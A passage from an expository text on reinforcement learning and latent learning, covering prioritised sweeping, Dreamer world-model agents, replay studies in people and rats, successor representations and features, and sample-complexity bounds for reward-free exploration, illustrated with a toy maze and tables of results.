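*Prioritised sweeping* finds a good order for the updates. Andrew Moore and Christopher Atkeson developed it in 1993, and Jing Peng and Ronald Williams published a similar method the same year. When a state's value changes, the algorithm looks up which states and actions lead to that state and calculates how much each of their values would change. It puts them in a queue, with the largest change first, and updates the one at the front. That update can add new entries to the queue, and the algorithm continues until the remaining changes are too small to matter.

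In the longer maze, the value of L has fallen by 3. The only state leading to L is Y, whose value would fall by 2.7, so the algorithm updates Y. It then updates X, whose value falls by 2.43, and finally the value of going left at S, which falls by about 2.19. It makes only these three updates, none of them on the right-hand side of the maze. To find them, the algorithm must read the model backward, from a state to the states and actions that lead to it.

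### An actor and critic trained on imagined experience

An agent that receives camera images can't keep a table of every state. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced Dreamer, an agent that applies Dyna's idea with neural networks. One network compresses the images and past actions into a compact state. A second predicts the next compact state after an action, without producing an image, and a third is the reward predictor ("reward model" in the paper).

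Dreamer alternates between three activities. First, it trains the world model on stored sequences of real experience. Then it holds the world model fixed and trains an actor and a critic on imagined sequences. Each imagined sequence starts from a state in the stored data and runs for a set number of steps. The actor chooses the actions, and the world model predicts the results. The critic learns to match the predicted rewards plus its own estimate of the rewards after the last step. Because every part is a neural network, the algorithm can calculate how a small change in an action would affect later rewards and values, and it adjusts the actor to increase them. Finally, the actor chooses actions in the real environment, and Dreamer adds the results to the stored data.

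In the toy maze, a changed reward could alter the actor's choice at S as follows. The agent walks from L to A and finds a reward of 1. After training on such visits, the reward predictor gives 1 for A. The stored data still contain S, so some imagined sequences begin there. Those that go left now lead to a value of 0.9 and those that go right to 1.8, so training shifts the actor toward going right, even though the agent has taken no real step from S since the reward changed.

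This depends on further training between the change and the test. Dreamer doesn't look ahead when it acts, so if an experimenter stopped all training as soon as the agent had seen the new reward, the actor would still go left. The reward predictor also learns from old and new visits together. If it can't tell them apart, it predicts an average that may still favour left, and training on imagined outcomes would then keep the actor going left. An agent's behaviour after a change therefore depends partly on how quickly it forgets old rewards.

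Dreamer's original tests used 20 simulated control tasks with fixed rewards. After 5 million steps, it reached an average score of 823. PlaNet, an earlier agent with the same kind of world model, planned at every step and scored 332. The best agent without a world model scored 786 after 100 million steps. PlaNet ignored all rewards beyond its planning horizon, while Dreamer's critic estimated them, so these results don't show that training in imagination is generally better than decision-time planning.

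### Minecraft from recordings

The strongest demonstration of learning without acting comes from a later version, Dreamer 4. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft using only recordings, so it took no actions in the game during training. Finding diamonds requires a player to gather wood, make a series of better tools and dig for ore, which takes an experienced person about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that an earlier Dreamer found diamonds without human data, but it learned by playing the game for about 1,400 hours.

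The team first trained the world model to predict video from 2,541 hours of human play. They then trained a reward predictor and a policy that imitated the players. In the last phase, the policy practised inside the world model, and the algorithm reinforced behaviour that the reward predictor scored well. The table shows how often each agent obtained four items in 1,000 hour-long games, each in a new world. The first column is for an imitation policy built on Gemma 3, a general vision-language model.

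| Item | Gemma 3 imitation policy | Dreamer 4 before imagination training | Dreamer 4 after imagination training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 76.7% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ingot | 22.5% | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 11.2% | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

The iron pickaxe results are better evidence that imagined practice helped than the diamond result, which attracted the most attention but came from only seven successful games. The number of games in which the agent obtained the pickaxe rose from 169 to 290, and the average time it took fell from 17 minutes to 13.3.

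The recordings included labels for events such as mining a diamond, which the team turned into rewards for 20 tasks. In the imitation and imagination phases, half the data consisted of sequences in which a player completed one of these tasks. During the test, the agent followed a fixed list of tasks, from collecting logs to mining diamonds, so it didn't have to work out that a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. Dreamer 4 learned to reach rewarded outcomes without reaching them itself during training, but it relied on recordings of people who had. The study also didn't change what any outcome was worth.

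The first phase, which used no rewards, also needed surprisingly few recorded actions. When the team gave the model all the video but the players' actions for only 100 hours of it, the model's predictions of what an action would do still gained 85% of the benefit of having every action on one measure of image accuracy, and all of it on another. In another test, the model received actions only from Minecraft's ordinary world and saw two other realms, with different landscapes and materials, only in video without actions. In those realms, it still gained 76% and 80% of the benefit on the same two measures. An agent can apparently learn much of how a world works by watching, and learn what its own controls do from a smaller sample of recorded actions.

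### Do brains update values between choices?

People can solve revaluation problems, but a correct choice doesn't show whether they planned when they saw the options or had already updated the values, as Dyna does. Gershman, Markman and Otto tried to distinguish these possibilities in *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making* (2014). Participants learned a two-stage task, then found new rewards at the second stage without going through the first, and then returned to the first stage. In some conditions, a second task competed for their attention. From four experiments, the researchers concluded that the brain uses its model to simulate experience, which trains the stored values that then control the choice.

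*Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Otto and colleagues, 2018) used brain imaging to look for this process. Its 24 participants played thieves in a building, where a first choice led to one of two rooms and a second choice led to money. They then visited only the rooms. In half the blocks, the amounts had changed so that the other first choice was now better. Three 30-second rests interrupted this phase. In the final test, participants made the first choice four times without seeing the results, so they couldn't learn from the test.

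Participants switched in the revaluation blocks, where the rewards had changed, but not in the control blocks. To detect replay, the team used a face for the first stage and scenes for the second, or the reverse. During the rests, the team measured activity typical of the first-stage category, which participants had not seen since the rewards changed. Participants with more of this activity were more likely to switch, with a rank correlation of 0.54 in the revaluation blocks and −0.13 in the control blocks. Activity for the second-stage category did not predict switching. First-stage replay and participants' estimated prediction errors both declined over the three rests, which fits prioritised sweeping.

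These results support offline updating but don't prove it. The classifier could detect that a person's brain activity resembled the response to faces, for example, but not that the person was linking a particular face to a room and its new reward. The study also didn't manipulate replay, so people who were better at the task may simply have thought about it more during the breaks.

A 2021 study by Yunzhe Liu and colleagues came closer to isolating the transfer of value. Participants learned six sequences of pictures, with three starting points and two endings. They then learned that, from one starting point, only one of the two sequences led to a reward. After a rest, they preferred the sequences from the other starting points that ended in the same picture, although those sequences had not recently brought them a reward. The researchers concluded that replay during the rest had carried value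 to these other sequences. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* (2026) shows that a memory model can produce the same preference. In that model, reward strengthens the memory of an event, and resting with the rewarded picture in mind brings back memories of associated pictures, so the preference emerges after the rest without any calculation of value.

Other evidence suggests that updated values may not always affect choices. *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* reports that people's ratings of the first-stage options changed as if they had worked out after each outcome what they should have done, but their choices did not show this updating.

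### Which memories are worth replaying?

Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed in 2018 that the brain replays whichever step would most improve its future choices. *Exploring replay* explains that they treat each replayed step as a Dyna-style update of one stored value, and calculate how useful the update is by multiplying *gain* by *need*. Gain is how much more reward the agent would get by changing its policy at the replayed state. Need is how often the agent expects to visit that state, with later visits discounted, which is what a successor representation stores.

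In the original toy maze, updating left at S from 3.6 to 0.9 makes the agent switch to right and collect a value of 1.8 instead of 0.9, so the gain is 0.9. If the agent is about to return to S, the need is 1 and the update is worth 0.9, but if it will never see S again, the update is worth nothing. The theory also differs from prioritised sweeping when a change doesn't affect the agent's choice. If A's reward falls from 4 to 3, the value of left drops by 0.9 and prioritised sweeping queues the update, even though its gain is zero because the agent will still go left. Scoring updates one at a time is a problem in the longer maze, though, because Y has only one way forward. Correcting Y's value therefore has no gain on its own and is useful only as part of a sequence that reaches S.

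*Reservoir computing model of prefrontal cortex creates novel combinations* summarises the theory's main prediction, that replay should run backward from the reward after an unexpected outcome, when gain favours the states behind the animal. It should run forward before a run, because need then favours the states ahead. Liu, Dolan and colleagues (2019), in *Human Replay Spontaneously Reorganizes Experience*, found that human replay ran faster than the original experience and reversed direction after a reward. Igata, Ikegaya and Sasaki (2020), in *Prioritized experience replays on a hippocampal predictive map for learning*, recorded rats' hippocampal neurons replaying an efficient path that the rats had never used. They also found that the new behaviour stabilised only if the hippocampus was active during learning.

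Forward replay may instead be decision-time planning. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* describes a network that can pause to simulate a route before moving, which takes time, and finds that rats' replays during navigation resemble these simulations. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found support for this in people. Before a choice, their participants replayed possible future paths more when planning was more useful. After feedback, when value updating should be most useful, they mostly replayed paths they had visited less in the recent past. This looks more like preserving old memories than like using a reward to update the values of other paths.

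Mattar and Daw's scheme is also impractical because the agent must work out what an update would do to calculate its gain, so it has to try many updates to find the best one. Diekmann and Cheng (2023), in *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure*, avoid this with a simpler rule that selects steps by how strong the memory is, how similar it is to the step just replayed and whether it has come up recently. They report that this rule performs nearly as well. The evidence that brains replay experience in a useful order is therefore stronger than the evidence that they calculate how useful each replay would be.

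### Tolman's experiment in a simulation

Trappe (2026), in *Phasor Agents*, tested several of these mechanisms on a version of Tolman's latent-learning task. The agents explored a small grid for 80 episodes without external reward, but with a curiosity signal and a small penalty for each step. A goal then appeared, and the table gives the share of successful trials at that point, before any feedback from rewarded trials.

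| What the agent does between episodes | Success when the reward first appears |
|---|---|
| Dyna-Q: simulates steps from an exact record | 65.8% |
| Replays from a learned network model | 39.4% |
| Replays from the network model after a separate consolidation phase | 32.3% |
| No offline learning | 6.5% |
| Replays from the network model with its structure scrambled | 3.9% |

All but Dyna-Q are versions of Trappe's own design, which stores transitions in a network of coupled oscillators and uses sleep terms for its offline phases. Replay accounts for most of the difference between 39.4% and 6.5%, since both agents used the same curiosity-driven exploration. The scrambled condition kept the replay but destroyed its information, which rules out the possibility that extra updates help regardless of their content. Trappe attributes Dyna-Q's lead to its exact record of each step, whereas the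 network overlays its memories and recovers them with some noise.

The comparison supports the general claim that unrewarded exploration becomes useful once an agent can spread value through a model. It provides limited evidence beyond that, because it comes from a single-author company preprint and used a small grid that the agents could see in full. An agent can succeed on its first trial only by luck unless its simulated updates have already included the goal's location. The test is therefore closer to Seward's, in which rats ate in the end box before they chose, than to Tolman and Honzik's.

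### When the model is wrong

Simulated experience can also make an agent perform worse. In another of Trappe's experiments, agents learned mazes from starting points in one area and then had to reach the goal from elsewhere. Without replay, they succeeded 54.1% of the time. Replay from a scrambled model cut this to 8.8%, because the agents had practised on transitions that didn't exist.

Small errors matter too, because each imagined step starts from the previous prediction. If a model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, it has only a 49% chance of getting 14 steps in a row right. The original Dreamer limits the damage by starting each imagined sequence from a real state and using the critic to estimate rewards beyond the last imagined step. Hafner and colleagues took further precautions with Dreamer 4, such as adding a little noise to its earlier predictions so that it would tolerate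 small mistakes. People who played inside its world model completed 14 of 16 test tasks, compared with 5 for the best earlier model. But Dreamer 4 keeps track of only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change without reason. Even this accuracy took a lot of computing power, with the team training 2-billion-parameter models on between 256 and 1,024 specialised chips.

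Errors that make an outcome look better than it is are especially harmful because a planner picks the option with the highest predicted reward. Suppose an agent faces ten doors, each leading to a reward of 1, and its reward predictor assigns each door either 0 or 2 with equal probability. In all but about one case in a thousand, at least one door will have a predicted reward of 2. The agent will choose such a door and receive 1. An actor trained in imagination has the same bias, and its repeated training gives it many chances to learn to exploit these errors.

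Dreamer 4 could not discover such mistakes by acting during training, so the team kept its policy close to one that imitated human players. They also used ordinary play instead of the selected successes to train the part that predicts the next state. A model trained mainly on successful digging might predict that every tunnel leads to diamonds.

A model can also become out of date without the agent detecting it. Suppose the agent in the toy maze has learned that A pays 1 and now always goes right, and then A's reward returns to 4. The model still predicts 1, so simulated updates keep favoring right. More computation can't fix this, because the model doesn't contain the new reward. A variant called Dyna-Q+ adds a bonus to the simulated rewards of actions that the agent hasn't tried for a long time. The bonus grows until left looks better than right, and the agent goes to A and finds the reward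 of 4.

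## Why do stored predictions of future states handle some changes and miss others?

An agent with a world model can respond to any change the model contains, but only after a search or a series of simulated updates. The *successor representation* avoids most of this work by storing a table of how often, with discounting, the agent can expect to visit each state from each starting point. If the agent keeps a separate list of rewards, it can revalue its earlier choices as soon as one reward changes. But if a route changes, the table is out of date, and the agent may choose wrongly.

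### Expected visits multiplied by reward

Dayan (1993) showed in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* how TD learning could build such a table. He argued that an agent should treat two states as similar if similar states follow them. The network critic described earlier misjudged R because R looked like L, but in a successor table the two junctions have nothing in common, since one leads to A and the other to B.

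The entry for state x, after action a in state s, is

M(s, a, x) = E[I(s₁ = x) + γ × I(s₂ = x) + γ² × I(s₃ = x) + …]

Here s₁ is the first state the agent reaches, s₂ the second and so on. I(…) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false, and E means the average over everything that might happen. (Some versions also count the starting state, which changes the numbers but not the argument.) The value of an action is the expected number of visits to each state multiplied by the reward there, added up over all states:

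Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, x) × R(x)

For the toy maze, the table has four rows.

| Starting point and action | Visits to L | Visits to A | Visits to R | Visits to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, left | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| S, right | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| L, forward | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R, forward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With rewards of 4 at A and 2 at B, left is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 and right 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, as before. The agent learns each row with a version of the critic's rule:

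M(s, a, ·) ← M(s, a, ·) + α × [1(s′) + γ × M(s′, a′, ·) − M(s, a, ·)]

The dot stands for the whole row, and 1(s′) is a row with a 1 for the state just reached and zeros elsewhere. The agent's next action is a′. A count of visits replaces the reward, so the agent can learn the table while the maze contains no rewards.

This learning is still gradual. Even at a learning rate of 1, the agent learns on its first trip to the left that S leads to L and that L leads to A, but the row for S includes no visits to A until the second trip. In a longer maze, knowledge of the goal spreads back as slowly as value does in simple TD learning, so a rat with such a table would probably also have needed an eligibility trace or replay to match Tolman and Honzik's results.

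### One change in the reward, one in the route

Suppose the experimenter places the agent at L and it finds a reward of 1 at A. As with the predictor of arrivals at A described earlier, the agent only has to change its reward entry for A, so left is now worth 0.9 and the agent chooses right on its first try. If it learns rewards at a rate of 0.1, the entry for A drops below 2 on the eleventh visit from L, and the agent's preference then switches. The actor-critic agent needed eleven trips from S as well.

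Now suppose A still pays 4 and B still pays 2, but L leads to B and R leads to A. The agent learns this by starting at L and at R. It corrects the rows for both junctions, so it now values L at 2 and R at 4. The rows for S don't change, because the learning rule updates only the row for the state the agent has just left. They still predict 0.9 visits to A after a left turn, so the agent values left at 3.6 and right at 1.8, when the correct values are 1.8 for left and 3.6 for right.

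More trips to the left don't solve the problem either. The value of left falls toward 1.8, the outdated value of right, but never below it, so an agent that always picks the higher value would keep going left. It has to try right at least once to find out that right has improved.

*Accounting for multiscale processing in adaptive real-world decision-making via the hippocampus* (Mehrotra and Dubé, 2023) illustrates the same failure with a chain of four states. When the third state stops leading to the fourth, the agent corrects only the third state's row. The rows for the first and second states still predict visits to the fourth, although they should now predict none.

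Looking one step ahead from S to the corrected value of L would be enough in the toy maze but, as with stored values, not if X and Y were between S and L.

*Predictive representations* (2024), a review of these methods, describes a general trade-off between efficiency and flexibility. An agent that stores the answers to certain questions can look them up with little computation, but it can answer only those questions accurately. An agent with a successor table can work out what left is worth if A gives a reward of 1, but not if L leads to B, because each entry combines several steps into one number and the agent can't separate them.

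### The table assumes that the agent won't change its habits

The expected visits also depend on the policy the agent followed while learning them. In the version of the maze where a door at L leads to C, an agent that explores at random goes through the door half the time, so its row for S and left contains 0.45 visits to A and 0.45 to C. If the reward is 4 at A and 0 at C, the agent values left at 0.45 × 4 = 1.8, the same as right, even though left would be worth 3.6 to an agent that always continued to A.

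If the agent learns that C is empty and stops opening the door, the entry for C falls toward zero. Suppose A's reward then drops to 1, and the experimenter puts the agent in C, where it finds a reward of 10. The agent records the new reward but multiplies it by an expected number of visits close to zero, so it values left at about 0.9 and goes right, missing a route worth 9. The best choice at L has changed even though the corridors haven't, and the row for S is still based on the old choice. Some newer methods, such as the forward-backward representations in the next section, deal with this by learning predictions for many policies.

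### Two ways to repair the table

*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) tested these limits in simulated mazes. In the latent-learning task, the agent explored at random and was then placed directly on a reward. In the detour task, it learned a path to a reward and then encountered a new barrier, but only from the square next to it. In the *policy revaluation* task, which was like the example with the door, the agent learned to head for one reward and then found a larger one in a part of the maze it had stopped visiting. In each task, the researchers checked which path the agent preferred before it had made any new trip from the start.

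They compared the original method with two variants. The first stores single steps, such as "S leads to L" and "L leads to B", and calculates the table from them whenever it has to choose. This repairs the row for S in the toy maze because the second step is now correct. But the calculation still assumes the agent will act as it has in the past, so this variant fails at policy revaluation.

The other variant, SR-Dyna, corrects the stored table between choices by replaying past steps. It picks each step at random, favouring recent ones, and updates that step's row using the best next action under the current rewards, even if the agent took a different one at the time. In the toy maze, with a learning rate of 0.1, seven replays of each turn at S are enough for the agent to value right above left. The simulation of policy revaluation used 10,000 replayed steps.

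| Agent | Latent learning | Detour | Policy revaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored values, plus one step of lookahead | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Successor table learned from experience | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Table recalculated at each choice | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| SR-Dyna with enough replay | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| SR-Dyna with too little replay | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Dyna-Q with enough replay | Passes | Passes | Passes |
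| Dyna-Q with too little replay | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The failures come from what each agent stores. Russek and colleagues found no parameter settings that made a failing method pass, although bad settings could make a successful one fail. The ordinary successor table passed the latent-learning test even though it was learned from random wandering, which makes the values too low. Because the maze had only one reward, places closer to it still had higher values, so the agent could reach the reward by moving to the highest-valued neighbouring square.

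The limit on the recalculated table comes from a hypothesis about brains. The researchers assumed that one brain area predicts future states before another attaches rewards to them, so the first area cannot use rewards to work out which action will be best. The designer of an artificial agent can drop this restriction, which makes the method ordinary planning.

They proposed this arrangement partly because of lesion studies in rats. Damage to one part of the striatum, a region that receives dopamine signals resembling TD errors, stops rats from responding to outcome devaluation. After damage to a neighbouring part, rats keep responding to devaluation even after the long training that normally makes them insensitive to it. On the researchers' account, both parts learn the same way, but one receives successor predictions and the other only the current state. The lesion results fit this account,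 but they also fit the older view that one part supports planning and the other habits.

### Do people make the same mistake?

If people rely partly on a successor table, they should handle changes in reward better than changes in route. Momennejad and colleagues tested this in 2017. Participants first learned two sequences of three stimuli, each ending in a different reward. They then saw the sequences again without the first stimulus. In one condition the two rewards had changed places, and in the other the two final stimuli had changed places and kept their rewards. Finally, participants said which starting stimulus they preferred.

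The comparison is fair because the correct answer is the same in both conditions. In the toy maze, swapping the rewards at A and B makes left worth 1.8 and right worth 3.6, and so does swapping the places that L and R lead to. A person who planned with an accurate world model would change preference both times, while someone who relied on old values would not change either time.

According to *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (Giallanza, Campbell and Cohen, 2024), participants did much better than chance after both reward changes and route changes but were far from perfect, and they did slightly better after reward changes. A mixture of planning and old values can explain the imperfect scores but not the difference between the conditions. Suppose, for illustration, that people plan on 60% of choices, use a successor table on 15% and use old values on the rest. They would change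 preference 75% of the time after a reward change and 60% of the time after a route change. Without the successor table, the two figures would be equal.

The result supports some use of successor predictions, but the small difference means people also had other ways of handling the changed route. They may have planned fully, looked only one step ahead or replayed the earlier step. In the 2018 brain-imaging study of participants playing thieves, people with more first-stage replay were more likely to switch after a change in reward. Someone with a complete successor table should be able to switch without any replay, so this correlation fits Dyna-Q better, though it doesn't show that the replay caused the switching.

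Giallanza and colleagues propose an explanation without a successor table. Their model stores each experience separately, as a record of a stimulus, its context and what followed. The context is a running blend of recent stimuli with contexts retrieved from memory. When a new stimulus appears, the model compares it and the current context with every stored record, then averages the recorded outcomes, giving more weight to closer matches. Giallanza and colleagues report that this combination of memory and context is enough to reproduce the human results for both kinds of change.

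This seems plausible, because memory for single events would also produce imperfect scores. After a change of route, a person's memory would contain old records of L followed by A and new records of L followed by B, so someone who retrieved a mixture would sometimes choose wrongly. The difference between the two conditions therefore doesn't establish that people store expected visits.

Preventing replay might help distinguish the explanations. Russek and colleagues suggest shortening the rest periods or giving participants a distracting task. If people use SR-Dyna, they should then perform worse after a change in route but not after a change in reward, whereas if they use Dyna-Q, they should perform worse after either change. If they instead retrieve memories at the moment of choice, there is no obvious reason to expect either pattern.

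### Does it matter how a rat explores?

Because the successor table depends on policy, two animals should be able to explore the same maze for the same time and learn different things. Rat studies had found this long before anyone tried to model it. In 1946, Karn and Porter (called Karn and Munn in the simulation study below) gave groups of rats different experience of a maze before putting food in it. One group explored on five days, and each trial ended when the rat reached the empty place where food would later be. A second group explored for the same length of time, but the experimenters removed those rats from wherever they were. The first group later learned the rewarded route fastest. The second still did better than rats with no experience of the maze and rats that had only got used to confinement.

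Sutherland and Linggard found a related effect in 1982, using a pool in which rats had to swim to a hidden platform. Some rats had earlier been on the platform in its correct place, some on a platform in the wrong place and some in an unrelated pool in another room. Those that knew the correct place were clearly fastest. Those that knew the wrong place were at first slower than the rats from the other room, but soon overtook them. (Other experiments that placed rats directly at a goal have had conflicting results.)

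In *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026) simulated these designs with a neural-network version of the successor representation. Their agents had 50 trials without reward, then 50 with a reward of 5 at the goal. The environment was either an open 10-by-10 grid or a 14-unit maze like Tolman's, and the agent received either a unique code for each location or features from camera images. The team ran each condition 30 times.

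| Experience before the reward | Rats | Simulated agents |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted: trials end at the future goal | Learned fastest in both studies | Learned fastest |
| Continuous: exploration for a set time | Slower than targeted, faster than none | Slower than targeted, faster than none |
| Mistargeted: trials end at a wrong place (grid only in the simulation) | Slower than none at first, then faster | Faster than none overall, but the worst in early trials with image input |
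| None | Slower than targeted and continuous | Slowest overall |

After targeted exploration, the agent's predictions near the goal were already similar to those of an agent that had learned with rewards. The same exploration designs did not have this effect on Dyna-DQN, a neural-network version of Dyna. The researchers concluded that the effect occurs because the successor representation depends on the agent's policy.

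That conclusion needs some caution. In a separate test, the successor agent benefited from having one-way doors present during exploration, but Dyna-DQN did not. Menezes and colleagues attribute this to Dyna-DQN not building a transition model before the reward appeared. If so, Dyna-DQN does not represent model-based agents in general well. Trappe's Dyna-Q agents, for example, clearly benefited from unrewarded exploration.

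The targeted agents also had extra training. To imitate a rat's short confinement in the goal box, the researchers made the agents in every condition except the continuous one replay a step from the goal to itself. This greatly increases expected visits to the goal, because with a discount of 0.9, a state that always leads back to itself counts as 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or ten visits, instead of one. Without these updates, agents failed in the grid and learned more slowly and less reliably in the maze. Part of the targeted agents' advantage may therefore come from the simulated confinement rather than the route they explored.

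An old objection to the rat experiments is that they contained hidden rewards. Karn and Porter's targeted group always left the maze from the future food location, so if leaving was pleasant, the rats had a reason to go there. This could explain why they beat the continuous group, but it can't easily explain why the continuous group, which left from many places, beat the rats with no experience of the maze.

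The simulation suggests another reason why Tolman and Honzik's unfed rats improved a little before there was any food. A network that has seen only zero rewards usually predicts rewards close to zero rather than exactly zero. If its reward estimate for the goal happens to be 0.01 and it predicts ten visits there, the goal has a value of 0.1, which may be enough to attract the agent. Menezes and colleagues propose this explanation for the slight improvement their agents showed during exploration, but nobody has shown that it happens in rats.

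### From a table of states to a list of features

A successor table grows quickly. With 1,000 states it needs a million entries, and a million more for each extra action. *Successor features* avoid this by predicting properties of future states instead of the states themselves. Each state has a list of numbers, φ(s), that describes it. A network learns ψ(s, a), the discounted sum of those numbers that the agent can expect after an action. If reward is a weighted sum of the features, the agent can calculate value from the same weights:

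R(s) = φ(s) · w, so Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. Suppose A contains 4 food pellets and B contains 2 drops of sweet water, and each pellet or drop has a weight of 1. At S, the successor features are 3.6 pellets and no water for going left, and no pellets and 1.8 drops for going right. If illness puts the agent off the pellets and their weight falls to 0.25, left is worth 0.9 and right is still worth 1.8, so the agent goes right on its first try. The new weight also corrects the value of every other place with pellets, which would not happen if the agent used a table with a separate reward for each state.

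Features can also help in unfamiliar places. When Menezes and colleagues tested their agents at a location they had not used in training, the agent with image features predicted a path toward the goal. The agent with a unique code for each location did not, because a new code has nothing in common with the old ones.

The choice of features determines which changes the agent can handle. Suppose the experimenter leaves 1 pellet at A instead of 4, and each pellet is worth the same as before. In the original successor table, this changes A's reward, and the agent can correct it by updating one entry. With successor features, it changes what A contains but not the weight of a pellet, so the agent still expects 3.6 discounted pellets from a left turn. It makes the wrong choice until it relearns or replays the route.

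Successor features can also fail when reward is not a weighted sum of the features. Suppose one turn always leads to 2 pellets, while another leads to 4 pellets or none with equal probability. Both have a successor feature of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 pellets. Now suppose the agent can eat only 2 pellets, so any more are worthless. The first turn is still worth 1.8, but the second is worth only 0.9 because it provides food half the time. Since the two predictions are identical, any weight on the number of pellets gives both turns the same value.

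Adding a feature for "some food is present" would solve this example. Its successor features are 0.9 for the first turn and 0.45 for the second, so a weight of 2 gives the correct values. But if the designer adds the feature only after the reward is known, the agent has to learn its predictions from further trips or stored experience. Giving every state its own feature would allow a weighted sum to represent any reward that depends only on the state, but it would also bring back the enormous table.

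## How much can an agent learn before it knows what is rewarded?

A designer who uses successor features has to choose them before knowing which rewards will matter. An agent that explores a maze before anything is rewarded has the same problem. It can't tell which corridors it will need later, so it has to learn enough about all of them. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much experience that takes.

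The set-up is a mathematical version of Blodgett's experiment. The agent explores for a number of episodes of equal length and records which state follows each action, but receives no reward. Exploration then stops, and the agent receives a *reward function*, a rule that assigns a reward between 0 and 1 to every action in every state. Using only this function and its records, the agent must find a policy whose expected total reward is within a small ε of the best possible. The records must be good enough to do this for every reward function, even one that an opponent picks after reading them.

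This agent learns the reward for every place at once, unlike a rat that finds food in one box. Jin and colleagues argue that the difference hardly matters, because an agent that has visited the important places often enough to know where its actions lead would also have found any rewards there.

### Practising every destination

Exploring at random can be very slow. If a corridor has 20 junctions with two turns each, and any wrong turn sends the agent back to the start, a random walker gets through about once in a million attempts. Jin and colleagues' algorithm instead learns to reach each place deliberately. Steps 1 and 2 are its exploration phase, and steps 3 and 4 are its planning phase.

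1. Pick a state and a step number, and invent a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step. Use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to find policies that get there, and have them choose at random on arrival so that every action gets a trial. Do this for each state and step.
2. Pick one of these policies at random, follow it for an episode and record what happens. Repeat many times.
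3. Count how often each action led to each next state. If left led to L in 95 of 100 trials, estimate the probability as 0.95.
4. When the reward function arrives, plan with these estimates.

While it explores, the agent pursues rewards that it invents itself. Behaviourists suspected that Tolman's rats had a head start because reaching the goal box was already rewarding in some unnoticed way. The invented rewards can't give the agent that kind of head start, because it makes each place the rewarded one in turn.

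Some places are almost impossible to reach, and the agent can neglect them. Suppose a maze has 25 squares, four possible moves and 10 steps per episode, with a maximum total reward of 10 and ε set to 0.2. The algorithm can then neglect a square at a given step if every policy reaches it at that step in fewer than 4 of 100,000 episodes. Together, the neglected squares can change the expected total reward by at most 0.1.

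### The price of not knowing the reward

Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions in each state and H the number of steps in an episode. (S and A don't stand for places in the toy maze.) Jin and colleagues showed that their algorithm needs roughly H⁵S²A/ε² episodes. They also proved that, in the hardest environments, any algorithm needs at least roughly H²S²A/ε². Doubling the number of states therefore quadruples the number of episodes needed, and so does halving ε.

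Later work closed the gap between H⁵ and H². *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the first algorithm wastes episodes because it learns to reach one state at a time. Kaufmann and colleagues instead calculated a limit on how wrong the agent's value estimates could be under any reward function and used it to guide exploration, which reduced H⁵ to H⁴. Ménard and colleagues reached H³ with an exploration bonus that shrinks faster as visits accumulate. After 100 visits to a state, the bonus is 0.01 instead of the usual 0.1. Ridel and Cohen then proved in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) that no algorithm can improve on H³ if the effects of actions may change from one step of an episode to the next.

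The table applies the main terms to the 25-square maze. These terms omit constants and logarithms, so the ratios between the values are more informative than the values themselves.

| What the agent must handle | Result | Episodes | In the 25-square maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reward | Enough for Jin and colleagues' algorithm | H⁵S²A/ε² | 6.25 billion |
| Any reward | Enough for Kaufmann and colleagues' algorithm | H⁴S²A/ε² | 625 million |
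| Any reward | Enough for Ménard and colleagues' algorithm, and the minimum that Ridel and Cohen proved | H³S²A/ε² | 62.5 million |
| Any reward | The minimum that Jin and colleagues proved | H²S²A/ε² | 6.25 million |
| One reward, known from the start | Minimum | H³SA/ε² | 2.5 million |

Not knowing the reward multiplies the amount of experience an agent needs by S, the number of states, which is 25 here. An agent that knows the reward only has to estimate the average value of the states each action leads to, while one that doesn't has to estimate the probability of every possible next state. Jin and colleagues' proof uses actions that each lead to one of many end states, all about equally likely. If half of those states later turn out to be rewarded, the best action is the one that leads to that half slightly more often. Since any half could be rewarded, the agent has to know all the probabilities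 accurately.

The numbers in the table are large because the results of moves are partly random. If each move always has the same result and the agent knows this, it needs to try each move only once, which takes 100 trials in a maze of 25 squares. The rats' mazes were of this kind, so the table doesn't conflict with how quickly they learned. Reward-free exploration can also save episodes overall if the reward changes often. An agent that started again for each new reward would have used as many episodes after 25 rewards.

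The saving is larger if the designer can list the likely rewards beforehand. The main term then grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, and the extra factor of S disappears. But such summaries leave out lower-order terms, which can be much larger than the main term. Jin and colleagues' full bound includes a second term, H⁷S⁴A/ε, which is 78 trillion in the 25-square maze, or 12,500 times the main one. With a list of candidates, an earlier algorithm had a second term of 500 trillion, which Ridel and Cohen cut to 125 million, still 50 times their main term.

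### Seeking out disagreement

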